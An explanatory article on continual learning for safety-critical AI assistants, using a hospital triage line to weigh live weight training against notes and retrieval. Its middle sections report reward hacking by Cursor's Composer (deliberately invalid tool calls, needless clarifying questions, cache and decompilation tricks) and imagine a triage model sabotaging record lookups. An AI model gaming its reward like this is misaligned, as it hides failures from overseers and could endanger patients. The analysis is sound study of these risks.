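# Updating safety-critical AI assistants from their deployment logs

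## What a deployment log contains and what an update changes

An AI assistant is a program built around a language model, a neural network that produces text in reply to text. A developer trains the model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network acts on the others, and then deploys the assistant. The deployment log is the stored record of the assistant's use from then on. It contains users' requests, the assistant's answers, users' reactions, whatever connected tools returned and, occasionally, information about outcomes. The developer, or the hospital or company that runs the assistant, can use the log to change the assistant. Continual learning means doing this repeatedly while trying to keep what the assistant already does well. Online updating is a form of continual learning in which the deployed system changes at short intervals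 based on its own recent use.

The motive for updating models from their logs is mostly frustration that deployment experience is wasted. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), which proposes a method of online updating, starts from the complaint that a deployed model meets an endless supply of real tasks and "gains nothing from these interactions". The newsletter Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes the same thing as a maintenance problem. A user corrects the system, somebody patches the instructions and closes the ticket, and weeks later the same kind of mistake comes back.

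Some assistants' mistakes can hurt people, and so can attempts to fix them. An assistant is safety-critical if a wrong answer, in ordinary use, can lead to death or serious injury. This depends on the job more than on the model. The same model may draft referral letters in one office, where an error wastes somebody's afternoon, and help decide who needs an ambulance in another. An assistant is still safety-critical when a human stands between it and the patient, since a tired nurse with eleven callers waiting may well pass on a bad suggestion.

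### One call through the log

A hospital telephone line might use an assistant to advise triage nurses on about 500 calls a day. The nurse types in what the caller reports, the assistant proposes how urgent the case is and what to do, and the nurse decides what to tell the caller. The nurse is the user, and the caller is an affected third party, someone who bears the results of the assistant's output but does not operate it.

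At 2:10 one morning, a man calls about his 71-year-old mother, who has been dizzy and vomiting since the afternoon. The nurse types this in, and the assistant suggests small sips of water and a visit to her doctor within 24 hours. The nurse replaces the advice about the doctor with "emergency department tonight" and tells the son to set off, because she heard the mother talking in the background and her speech sounded slurred. The nurse doesn't type that reason because she has another call.

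The log now holds the nurse's summary, the assistant's answer, the edit, the time and, if the hospital has set up logging well, the versions of the model and its instructions. Three days later a discharge letter may record a stroke. But if the son drove to a nearer hospital that shares no records with this one, the outcome field will stay empty permanently.

Researchers who train models on logs define an entry in much this way, but without the outcome. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) defines it as a triple (*x*, *y*, *u*): the task *x* with its context, the logged response *y*, and the user's next turn *u*. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) uses a further exchange of *T* turns instead of a single next turn, where *T* may be zero. On the triage line, *x* is the nurse's summary, *y* the advice and *u* the edit. Leaving out the outcome is reasonable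 for a chatbot, whose user is usually the person who wanted the answer, but a hospital has to add the mother's outcome itself, by matching calls to later medical records.

Even what the log does record is hard to interpret. The edit might mean that dizzy callers over 70 should always come in, that the assistant should ask about speech, or only that this nurse is cautious at night. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* treats this as the central difficulty: one user turn may imply several changes, each suited to different conditions, or may give no reliable basis for any lasting change. Another difficulty is that the usual kind of training from experience needs a reward signal, a number that training tries to raise, and *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* points out that real use rarely supplies one. It supplies text, such as an error message or a discharge letter, and somebody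 has to decide how to turn that into a number or a lesson.

### Drift in the cases and drift in the assistant

Distribution drift is a change over time in the cases an assistant handles or in the right answers to them. It can make an assistant that performed well in March perform badly in October, even if the assistant itself has not changed. There are several kinds of drift, and they need different repairs.

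Sometimes the mix of cases changes while the right advice for each case stays the same. Suppose the assistant errs on 2% of calls about adults and 10% of calls about infants. If infants make up 5% of calls, it makes an average of 12 errors in a day of 500 calls. Then the town's children's clinic closes, its calls come to the hospital, and the share about infants rises to 20%. The assistant now makes an average of 18 errors in 500 calls.

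Rates of illness can also change while each illness keeps producing the same symptoms. Suppose 60% of callers with influenza report fever and a cough, and 10% of all other callers do. In September, when 5% of callers have influenza, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a caller who reports both symptoms has it as (0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1), or 24%. In January, when 30% of callers have influenza, the same calculation gives 72%. The same report therefore probably indicates influenza in January but not in September.

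The correct answer can also change while the callers and their injuries stay the same. For example, an old guideline might have let callers on blood thinners who had bumped their heads stay home under observation, and a new one might send them all for a scan. The log would then contain hundreds of answers that nurses approved but that are now wrong, and a developer who trained on all of it would teach the assistant the old rule.

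Behavioural drift is a change over time in what the assistant does when given the same case. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a 2026 preprint by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes the assistant's output as a draw from a distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*), where *x* is the input and *z* is the system's internal state, including its weights, stored memories and the conversation so far. In a frozen system, *z* does not change. Behavioural drift comes from changes in *z*, whereas distribution drift is a change in *x* or in which output is right for a given *x*. The hospital can check for behavioural drift by replaying a fixed set of old calls every week. Each call needs several replays because a model that samples its words will give somewhat different answers to the same case even when nothing has changed.

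Behavioural drift is sometimes desirable. When the head-injury guideline changes, the hospital wants the assistant to handle head-injury calls differently and all other calls as before.

A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that the weights behind a model's name will not change, but that updates to the surrounding machinery (the request router, the safety classifiers, the sampling logic) occasionally shift behaviour slightly. The shift can be larger. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records a bug in image encoding that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna understood pictures. OpenAI fixed it on 25 September, three days after releasing the models, kept their names, and recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations.

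### Where an update lands, and how fast

The simplest way to change the assistant is to edit its prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every request. The hospital could add a line telling the assistant to ask about speech whenever an older caller is dizzy. Anyone can read the line, and it takes effect on the next call. Much of what vendors describe as learning is this kind of change. S&P Global (2026) notes that a model in use typically has frozen weights, and that its apparent learning is better understood as a response to the instructions and context it receives. Whatever a model picks up within a conversation is lost when the conversation ends.

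The hospital keeps longer-lasting notes in a store of text outside the model, including its guidelines, local phone numbers and lessons from earlier calls. Software searches the store for passages relevant to the current call and adds them to the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article, compares a model that works this way to the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and can only check the clues he has tattooed on himself.

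An adapter changes the network slightly by adding a small set of weights, which the developer trains while the main model stays fixed. In the usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the developer keeps a large weight matrix *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, *BA*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, the adapter for that matrix holds 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. A hospital could have its own adapter on a model that thousands of other customers share, and could remove it later. Transformer reports that adapters work for small updates but not for large changes in skill.

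The last place an update can be made is the full set of weights, where training may alter anything the model does. Pacchiardi and colleagues group adapters with full weights because both change the system's parameters, but the two differ considerably in how easily a bad update can be undone. If the developer has kept an adapter separate, removing it restores the original model. Rolling back the full weights requires that someone saved an earlier version and can say which one was still good.

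How quickly to update is a separate choice from what to change. A hospital may hold back a one-line prompt edit for a quarterly release, and a developer with the right equipment can replace every weight in an afternoon. Speed determines how much evidence each change is based on. At 500 calls a day, an hourly update uses about 21 new calls, a daily one 500, and a quarterly one about 45,000. The discharge letter in the example took three days to arrive, so an hourly or daily update that uses only the newest calls will learn from the nurse's edit but never from the stroke.

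### Catastrophic forgetting

Changing weights, unlike changing notes, causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities or safeguards as it acquires new ones. This happens because the network uses the same weights for handling influenza and head injuries and for asking about allergies. When a developer trains it on new examples, the procedure adjusts the weights to reduce error on those examples, without measuring the effect on everything else the network does. Researchers first saw catastrophic forgetting in toy networks more than 35 years ago, and according to Transformer it is just as inevitable in large language models.

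To reduce forgetting, the developer can minimise *L*(new) + *λL*(old) instead of the error on new data alone, where *L* is the error and *λ* sets the weight of the old cases. Raising *λ* from zero reduces forgetting but slows learning, and at very large values the model barely learns. In practice, developers mix old data with the new, or train an adapter and leave the main weights unchanged. Mixing works only for abilities that someone thought to include in the old data, which is a problem for a triage line. A model trained every night in January on that month's calls may get steadily worse at heatstroke, and the decline won't be visible in the calls until June.

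Researchers disagree about how close anyone is to curing catastrophic forgetting. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, though Sutton has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. Some of the better evidence for a cure comes from Google's Nested Learning, a design in which some layers update quickly and others slowly. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a 2026 forum essay, describes a test in which models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with little usable training data. The ordinary model lost the ability to translate Manchu when it learned Kalamang. A version with three levels of memory scored nearly as well as it had with one language alone. But Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told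 Transformer that such methods are "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Liu's view is the safer assumption for a safety-critical assistant, because even if a model forgets less, its developers may not know what it forgot.

### Practice in 2026

The weights of most leading assistants stay fixed between releases. Anthropic releases each updated model under a new name. OpenAI lets customers stay on a fixed version, and also offers *chat-latest*, which changes with the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI replaced the version behind that name on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November, six to nine weeks apart, and each time recommended other models for production use.

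In medicine, the adaptation happens outside the model's weights. The healthcare configurations that OpenAI released on 24 November pair existing models with software for clinical questions and a dedicated index of medical sources. ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI's product for hospitals, combines medical evidence with the institution's own guidance (AJMC, 2026). ChatGPT for Clinicians lets a doctor save a common workflow as a reusable skill (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*). OpenAI has said it will not train models on conversations in the product (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*).

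Developers have gone furthest the other way in coding. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, retrains the weights of its Composer model on users' reactions and ships a new version as often as every five hours. This seems to conflict with *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, which found no frontier model that learns in its weights, and with Pacchiardi and colleagues, who describe weight changes after deployment as still under research. The disagreement is partly about terms. Those writers mostly have in mind a model that alters itself as it works, perhaps differently for each user, whereas Cursor collects reactions from all users, trains one shared model, tests it and then replaces the old version. Cursor's approach is more realistic for the triage line, and it needs no scientific breakthrough.

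There are three views on how to update an assistant from its logs. Cursor's engineers favour training the weights on live use because, they say, real users supply a signal that no simulation reproduces. Others would keep the weights fixed and let the assistant improve through notes, instructions and retrieval. Gradient Flow says updates to memories and instructions need comparatively few resources and can be inspected and reversed, though it expects some workloads to adopt weight updates too. The most cautious would change the model only in tested releases, some of them perhaps authorised by a regulator in advance. Their concern is that a model that updates while it serves people removes the distinction between training and deployment, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* argues, and that earlier safety tests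 then no longer describe the system in use.

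## The case for training on live use

Developers usually train an assistant in simulation. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Advocates of live training object that these simulations have no real users. Jackson and colleagues argue that developers can copy a programmer's computer fairly easily but not the programmer, and that a second model playing the programmer introduces errors of its own. For example, a simulated triage nurse might type tidy summaries and answer every question, and would never have to break off for another call.

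*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and shop customers, normally played by a language model. The people and the simulators played the customers in the same 165 tasks, and an index from 0 to 100 measured how closely the simulators matched the people. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The simulated customers tended to give all their details at once, showed little real uncertainty, and changed course after the agent's mistakes without objecting. The agent succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also rated the agent too generously, and GPT-5.1 overrated how human it seemed by 55% of the rating scale. More capable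 models were not reliably better at imitating users, so newer models may not solve the problem by themselves.

The people in this study were acting too, since each had instructions describing a trip or an order. A man whose mother is vomiting will probably behave less predictably than they did, which strengthens the argument for training on live use.

Federico Cassano, who led research on Cursor's Composer 2 model, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulation and then try tricks that earn reward only there. Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed argued more generally to Sequoia Capital that a model's approximations need constant updating because the world is so much more complex than any simulator.

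The other half of the case is that a model that isn't updated repeats its errors. Suppose the triage assistant gives the same dangerous advice to one caller a day. If the hospital discovers this just after a quarterly release, about 90 more callers will get that advice before the next one. A new line in the prompt could correct some such errors by the next call, but advocates think prompts can't correct them all. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the right way to use certain tools is very hard to describe briefly, whereas training can teach it. An experienced nurse's sense that a caller is playing down the pain may also be hard to describe but possible to teach through training.

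### Cursor's five-hour loop

Training on users' reactions is older than today's chatbots. Search companies have long used click logs to improve their engines, a precedent that *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* cites. In 2022, Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 online partly to collect feedback for training. Cursor has made the cycle of collecting feedback and training on it much faster.

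Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code at a programmer's request. Jackson and colleagues described in March 2026 how Cursor updates Composer in cycles of about five hours. Software on the programmer's own computer records what the programmer does with Composer's work. Cursor's servers gather these records, which total billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) per cycle, and convert the programmers' reactions into rewards. The training system then calculates how to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor runs the new checkpoint, or saved version of the model, through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to catch unexpected regressions. If there are no significant ones, Cursor puts the checkpoint into service.

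Cursor has not published the full reward. When the interviewer from Sequoia Capital asked about the reward signal in Composer's training, Cassano declined to answer, saying only that the live loop uses signs that a user was happy or sad about an answer.

Updating quickly keeps the training data on-policy, or nearly so, meaning that it comes from the same version of the model that is now in training. Suppose Monday's triage assistant sends too many dizzy callers to their own doctors, and an overnight update makes Tuesday's version send more of them to hospital. Monday's log contains reactions to the old behaviour. If the developer trains on that log again, the assistant will send even more callers to hospital, even if Tuesday's version already sends too many. The developer can only discover that problem from Tuesday's calls. Jackson and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid older data,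 which they say increases the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it stops helping.

Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%. The improvements are modest, and the first two are probably close to what the loop rewards. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error, but the figures come from programmers doing their own work, a setting that simulation fails to reproduce.

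Even Cursor's engineers treat live training as a finishing step. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, Cursor's infrastructure partner, told Sequoia Capital that in simulation a developer can have the model attempt one task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts. With a real user, the model gets one attempt per request, and the user suffers if it goes badly. Cassano added that a poor model would attract no users and so no feedback, which means the model has to be good before live training can begin.

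A hospital also has much less data than Cursor. A triage line that took 500 calls a day, at 2,000 tokens each, would need 1,000 days to produce a billion tokens. To copy Cursor's loop, the hospital would have to pool its logs with many other hospitals or find a method that learns more from each call.

### The reward hacks, and whether they work as bug reports

Composer learned to exploit its reward in at least two ways. One involved tool calls, which it often makes, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

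The other hack was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. If a good edit earns +1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0, the model does better by asking whenever an edit is less than 50% likely to succeed. Programmers do want questions about ambiguous requests, but Cursor's reward didn't penalize repeated questions, and the editing rate fell. Engineers noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

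Jackson and colleagues accept that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk, because a model can exploit every stage of Cursor's process for collecting users' reactions and turning them into rewards. But they argue that hacks are also harder to get away with. In simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. Real users object when the model fails to do what they need, so each attempted hack gives Cursor information it can use to improve the training.

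This is a fair description of coding, where Composer's users typically respond within an hour and can undo a bad edit. But Cursor's own examples only partly support it. Engineers found the needless questions by watching a graph of the editing rate, and the broken tool calls persisted because the pipeline discarded the evidence. Users may also like the hack, as many liked the flattery in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

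The reply is even weaker for the triage line. Suppose the assistant looks up each caller's medical record, and the developer discards calls in which the lookup fails. The assistant could learn to make the lookup fail on difficult calls, when the nurse most needs the record. Or it could learn to ask another question instead of assigning a level of urgency. The son would then answer questions while his mother's stroke progressed, and neither he nor the nurse would probably notice a problem, because careful questioning looks like good triage.

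In this case, the discharge letter would serve as the bug report. It took three days to arrive. In that time the line took 1,500 more calls, and Cursor's schedule would have produced 14 more checkpoints, some of them trained on calls that the hack had already affected. Whoever read the letter could correct the reward but not undo the injury.

A defender of live training could argue that nurses' edits arrive at once, so the developer could learn of most errors before they injured anyone. That is true of the errors nurses notice, but the developer would have to learn of the rest from injuries. Going back to simulation would not end reward hacking either. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, reports that during training on artificial tasks the model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache, and once decompiled a program to reconstruct the code it was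 supposed to write against. However, the hacks on these artificial tasks could not hurt anyone.

### Learning from a score

The standard way to turn a scored reaction into a change of weights is a policy gradient. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain it in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* using Tab, an earlier Cursor model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. In their simplified version, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

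The developer sets the threshold for sending a caller in by choosing the rewards. If a hospital penalized a missed emergency 99 times as heavily as a needless trip, the best policy would be to send in anyone with more than a 1% chance of an emergency. But the hospital could compute this reward only if it knew which calls were emergencies, and a nurse's acceptance of the advice doesn't establish that.

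Let π(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y* to request *x*, and *r*(*x*, *y*) the reward. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to change the weights so that the average reward *J* rises fastest:

∇*J* = E[ *r*(*x*, *y*) ∇ log π(*y* | *x*) ]

The average, E, is taken over the current model's answers. The method needs on-policy data because, after an update, old answers come from a different distribution and the estimate is no longer correct.

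Suppose the assistant has two answers for the dizzy caller, "doctor within 24 hours" with probability 0.7 and "hospital tonight" with probability 0.3. It gives the first, the nurse overrules it, and the reward is −1. The network computes the two probabilities from two scores. The gradient of the first answer's log probability is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 for the first score and −0.3 for the second. With a reward of −1 and a step size of 0.5, the update lowers the first score by 0.15 and raises the second by 0.15. The probability of "doctor within 24 hours" falls from 70% to about 63%. The reward contains no information about what was wrong with the answer, so the update would be the same if the nurse had objected only to the wording.

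Cursor released each new version of Tab to users, collected their reactions and began the next training step within 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these changes imply about 1% more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), if the number of requests stayed the same. So most of the benefit came from withholding suggestions that programmers would have rejected. Tab can learn this from more than 400 million requests a day, whereas the triage line would take over 2,000 years to reach that number.

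RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reproduced the Tab loop with open software. A small model's score for code completion rose from 4.532 to 6.897 out of 10, above the 6.545 of a model about 20 times its size. RLinf had too few real users, so another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored the completions. The experiment confirms that the update works with one attempt per request, but it provides no evidence that training on live reactions works better than training on simulated ones.

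### Learning from a correction

A nurse who changes "doctor within 24 hours" to "emergency department tonight" gives the developer a replacement answer to train the model on, which is more informative than a score. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tencent that does this with code. The system records where the assistant suggested code, waits until the programmer has finished working there, and treats whatever code is then in that place as the correct answer. A larger model trims it to the length of one suggestion, and filters remove faulty code and passwords.

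Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside customers it rose from 25.01% to 37.55%, so the model had learned more than Tencent's habits. The team also improved its filters and its mix of training examples during those months, and ran its main experiments on a fixed set of 50,000 examples. The result is therefore good evidence for learning from corrections but weaker evidence for doing so continuously.

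Echo depends on the assumption that users are responsible for the outcome and will keep working until it is right. Nurses are responsible too, but the nurse at 2:10 has to decide before anyone knows what is wrong with the mother, whereas a programmer can run the code before moving on. Dong and colleagues concede that even a programmer's final version may be a temporary compromise.

### Hindsight self-distillation

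Most users neither rewrite an answer nor rate it. According to *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), only 1–3% press a button such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which on the triage line would mean 5 to 15 calls a day. Many more send another message. Learning from these messages relies on an assumption stated in *UPSHIFT* (2026), that users who give feedback are on average trying to get a more satisfying response. The assumption can fail in a particular conversation, for instance because the user has moved on to the next part of the task or changed goals.

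*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) presents a method for learning from users' follow-up messages without converting them into scores. It builds on the observation that a model can often correct its answer after the user complains. The method gives the model the original request again with the user's next message inserted, and computes the new probability of each token in the original answer, without generating a new one. Training then moves the model's probabilities when it hasn't seen the follow-up towards these revised ones. This is self-distillation, since the same model is both teacher and student.

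With *x* for the request and its context, *y* for the answer and *u* for the user's next message, the quantity to minimise is

*L*(θ) = Σᵢ KL( π_θ(· | *x*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) ‖ π̄_θ(· | *x*, *u*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) )

Here θ stands for the weights and *y*₍<ᵢ₎ for the part of the answer before token *i*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The bar over the second π means the developer holds the teacher's probabilities fixed during the update.

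Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate the method with a user who asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Consider just the first two tokens, "YES" and the comma. Suppose that the only alternative to "YES" is "NO", that the only alternative to the comma is to stop, and that the probabilities are as follows:

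| Token in the original answer | Probability before the complaint | Probability with the complaint in view | Log of the ratio | KL at this position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 | 0.03 |
| comma | 0.60 | 0.06 | −2.30 | 1.04 |

For the comma, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.06) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.94), or 1.04. That is about 98% of the total, so training barely changes "YES" and mostly teaches the model to stop after it. The log ratios work like separate rewards for each token. If they replace the single reward in the policy gradient, the average update is the same as from minimising *L*.

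This method extracts more information from the nurse's edit than a score of −1 does. Given the words "emergency department tonight", the model assigns a low probability to "within 24 hours", while the probability of the advice about sips of water may barely change. But the method cannot recover the reason for the edit, which the nurse never typed, so the model may still learn to send every dizzy caller over 70 to the emergency department.

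Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the method on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. They trained on about 14,000 conversations from a subset that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback, and separately on 14,000 chosen at random. The results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, were:

| Test | Before | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
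|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but the data was poor by Cursor's standards. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the logged answers, so none of the data was on-policy. When the researchers trained the smaller Qwen3-4B only to imitate those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Hindsight self-distillation instead raised the score from 37.9 to 46.1, though it lowered the model's maths and coding score from 9.0 to 7.8. The AlpacaEval gain evidently came from users' follow-up messages, which imitation training doesn't use.

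Other evidence is less favourable. *Implicit User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* studied WildChat and a similar collection, and found that the content of users' feedback improved a model's answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones. Triage calls are probably closer to the complex questions, because age, medicines and several symptoms interact.

The method can also adapt a model quickly. In tests with simulated users, the trained model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. When the researchers reversed a user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model's behaviour soon reversed too. Unrelated follow-ups, such as a request to multiply 27 by 4, produced almost no update. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn, however, that the method does not distinguish benign feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. The triage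 line handles 50 calls in under two and a half hours, so such attempts could change its model within hours.

### Combining scores with hints

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains an assistant while it is in use, drawing on two kinds of information. Evaluative information shows how well an action worked, as when a nurse types "thanks, that worked". A reply such as "you should have asked about speech" also contains directive information, which shows what to change. After each turn, a separate judge model reads the user's reply or the tool's output and votes several times on whether the preceding action was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0). The majority vote becomes the reward in a policy-gradient update.

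The judge also decides whether the reply contains a usable correction. If so, it writes the correction as a short hint. Software adds the hint to the original prompt and trains the model towards the probabilities it then has, much as in hindsight self-distillation. The total loss is the sum of the two parts, by default with equal weights:

*L* = *L*(score) + *L*(hint)

Hints carry more information than scores, but nearly every turn yields a score, while many yield no hint. A poor hint can also shift the model's probabilities so far that training becomes unstable. Wang and colleagues therefore generate several candidate hints, keep the one that best preserves the model's own list of likely next tokens, and cap how strongly a hint can affect any one token.

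They tested the system on a personal assistant with three simulated users, each of whom had an unstated preference about style. One wanted homework that did not look machine-written. Training succeeded when the assistant's first reply satisfied the user's preference in three sessions running. Wang and colleagues compared their method with its two halves and with Mem0 and Cognee, two systems that store lessons as notes outside the weights. The average number of sessions needed was:

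| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining the two kinds of signal clearly helps, but the advantage over notes appears only when the users share a model. With separate models, training needed 15.0 sessions and notes 15.1. Wang and colleagues point out that notes, unlike changed weights, lengthen every later prompt. A larger weakness is that Qwen3-32B played all three users, even though the main argument for live training is that simulated users are unrealistic. The preferences were also easy to detect. The simulated teacher, for example, wanted warm phrases such as "well done!" The experiment therefore doesn't show whether live training could teach an assistant when dizziness suggests a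 stroke.

Cursor used a version of hint-based training for its commercial product Composer 2.5. When the model called a tool that did not exist, the developers inserted a reminder at that point listing the available tools. They then trained the model's probabilities on that turn towards those it produced with the reminder in place. This targeted the mistake directly, which the reward for the whole task could not do well because one bad call among hundreds hardly affects it.

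### Deciding which feedback to trust

Each of these methods will also learn from bad feedback. UNO, the system proposed in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, tries to limit the damage by sorting feedback before training on it. A language model first turns each user's reaction into rules, such as "ask older dizzy callers about their speech", and rewrites the original answer to follow them. UNO pairs the two answers, with the rewritten one marked as preferred, and then clusters similar requests and rules.

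For each cluster of requests, UNO measures what the paper calls a cognitive gap. The model writes its own rules for the same requests without seeing the feedback, and a second program scores how much these differ from the users' rules. If the gap is small, UNO trains an adapter on the preferred answers and keeps it only if it beats the original model in a simulated check. If the gap is large, or the adapter fails the check, UNO trains a critic instead. The critic comments on a draft, and the unchanged main model revises it. Requests unlike anything in the log go to the main model alone.

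Suppose 70% of feedback is sound, and that half of the sound feedback but only 5% of the unsound feedback is close to what the model would expect. By Bayes' rule, the unsound share of this close feedback is (0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 4%. For feedback far from the model's expectations, *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* assumes that the distance is unrelated to soundness, so the unsound share stays at 30%.

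When the guideline on head injuries changes, the triage nurses' corrections will be far from what a model trained on the old rule would predict. The hospital most needs the assistant to learn these corrections, but UNO cannot distinguish them from mistakes. Sending them to a critic is a sensible compromise, because the main model can still ignore its bad comments. However, the revision step made the average response time across all requests 1.5 to 1.8 times the original.

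UNO improved Qwen3-8B on all four groups of tasks in MemoryBench, a test of learning from logs. The largest gain was from 72.35 to 76.26 on short requests with short answers, and the smallest was from 63.41 to 64.23 on long requests with long answers. Sorting the feedback mattered, because training the whole model on the same pairs without sorting them lowered its score on short requests with long answers from 74.43 to 70.39, whereas UNO raised it to 77.09. A simulator wrote the user feedback in MemoryBench, but UNO also beat the alternatives on real conversations from WildChat, as judged by another model.

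The researchers also tried retrieving UNO's rules and adding them to the prompt as notes. On short requests with long answers, this scored 71.50 or 72.36, depending on the search method, below the unmodified model's 74.43. The result supports the advocates' claim that some lessons should be trained into the weights. But it is a single result from an eight-billion-parameter model, and the software chose rules by how closely they matched the new request, without checking whether they applied.

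## The case for learning through notes and retrieval, with the weights fixed

An assistant can also learn on the job by writing notes and retrieving them on later calls, while its weights stay fixed. HunterJay's *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum essay, argues that this can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. According to the essay, even a month's work supplies too little data to teach a model new things reliably through training, whereas a model can use a written lesson at once. When a developer releases a better model, the hospital can also give it the same notes, but would have to train a new adapter.

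HunterJay divides the text into short memories, which the model sees on every task, and longer documentation, which it can look up. In the essay's example, a model can take in a million tokens at a time and keeps half of that space free for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the other half fills up in 50 days. At that rate per call, a triage line with 500 calls a day would fill it in one day. Most of what the model learns from the calls therefore has to go into the documentation, so the quality of the search is very important.

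### From a correction to a note

The nurse at 2:10 had no time to explain why she sent the dizzy woman to hospital. If the hospital uses notes, somebody can ask her the next morning. The assistant drafts a rule from her edit, she adds the slurred speech, and a doctor checks the rule once the discharge letter arrives. The finished note might read:

> If a caller over 65 has new dizziness, ask about slurred speech. If it is present, advise the caller to go to the emergency department now. Source: nurse's edit, 14 January, 2:10; discharge letter, 17 January (stroke). Approval: clinical lead, 18 January. Review date: 18 July.

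A month later, a woman calls about her 80-year-old father, who feels as if the room is spinning. Software converts the nurse's summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the few notes with the closest embeddings and adds them to the prompt. The assistant suggests asking about the father's speech. If the rule turns out to be wrong, the hospital can delete the note so the software can't retrieve it for the next call.

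*Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) lists four ways stored information can fail to help, and each could happen to the dizziness note. The note may be unavailable, for instance because it is in a system the assistant cannot search. Somebody may have distorted it by shortening it to "dizzy and over 65: emergency department". The search may not select it, because "the room is spinning" more closely resembles a note about ear infections. Or the model may receive the note and fail to use it. A hospital can work on the first three problems in its own software, but the last depends heavily on the model.

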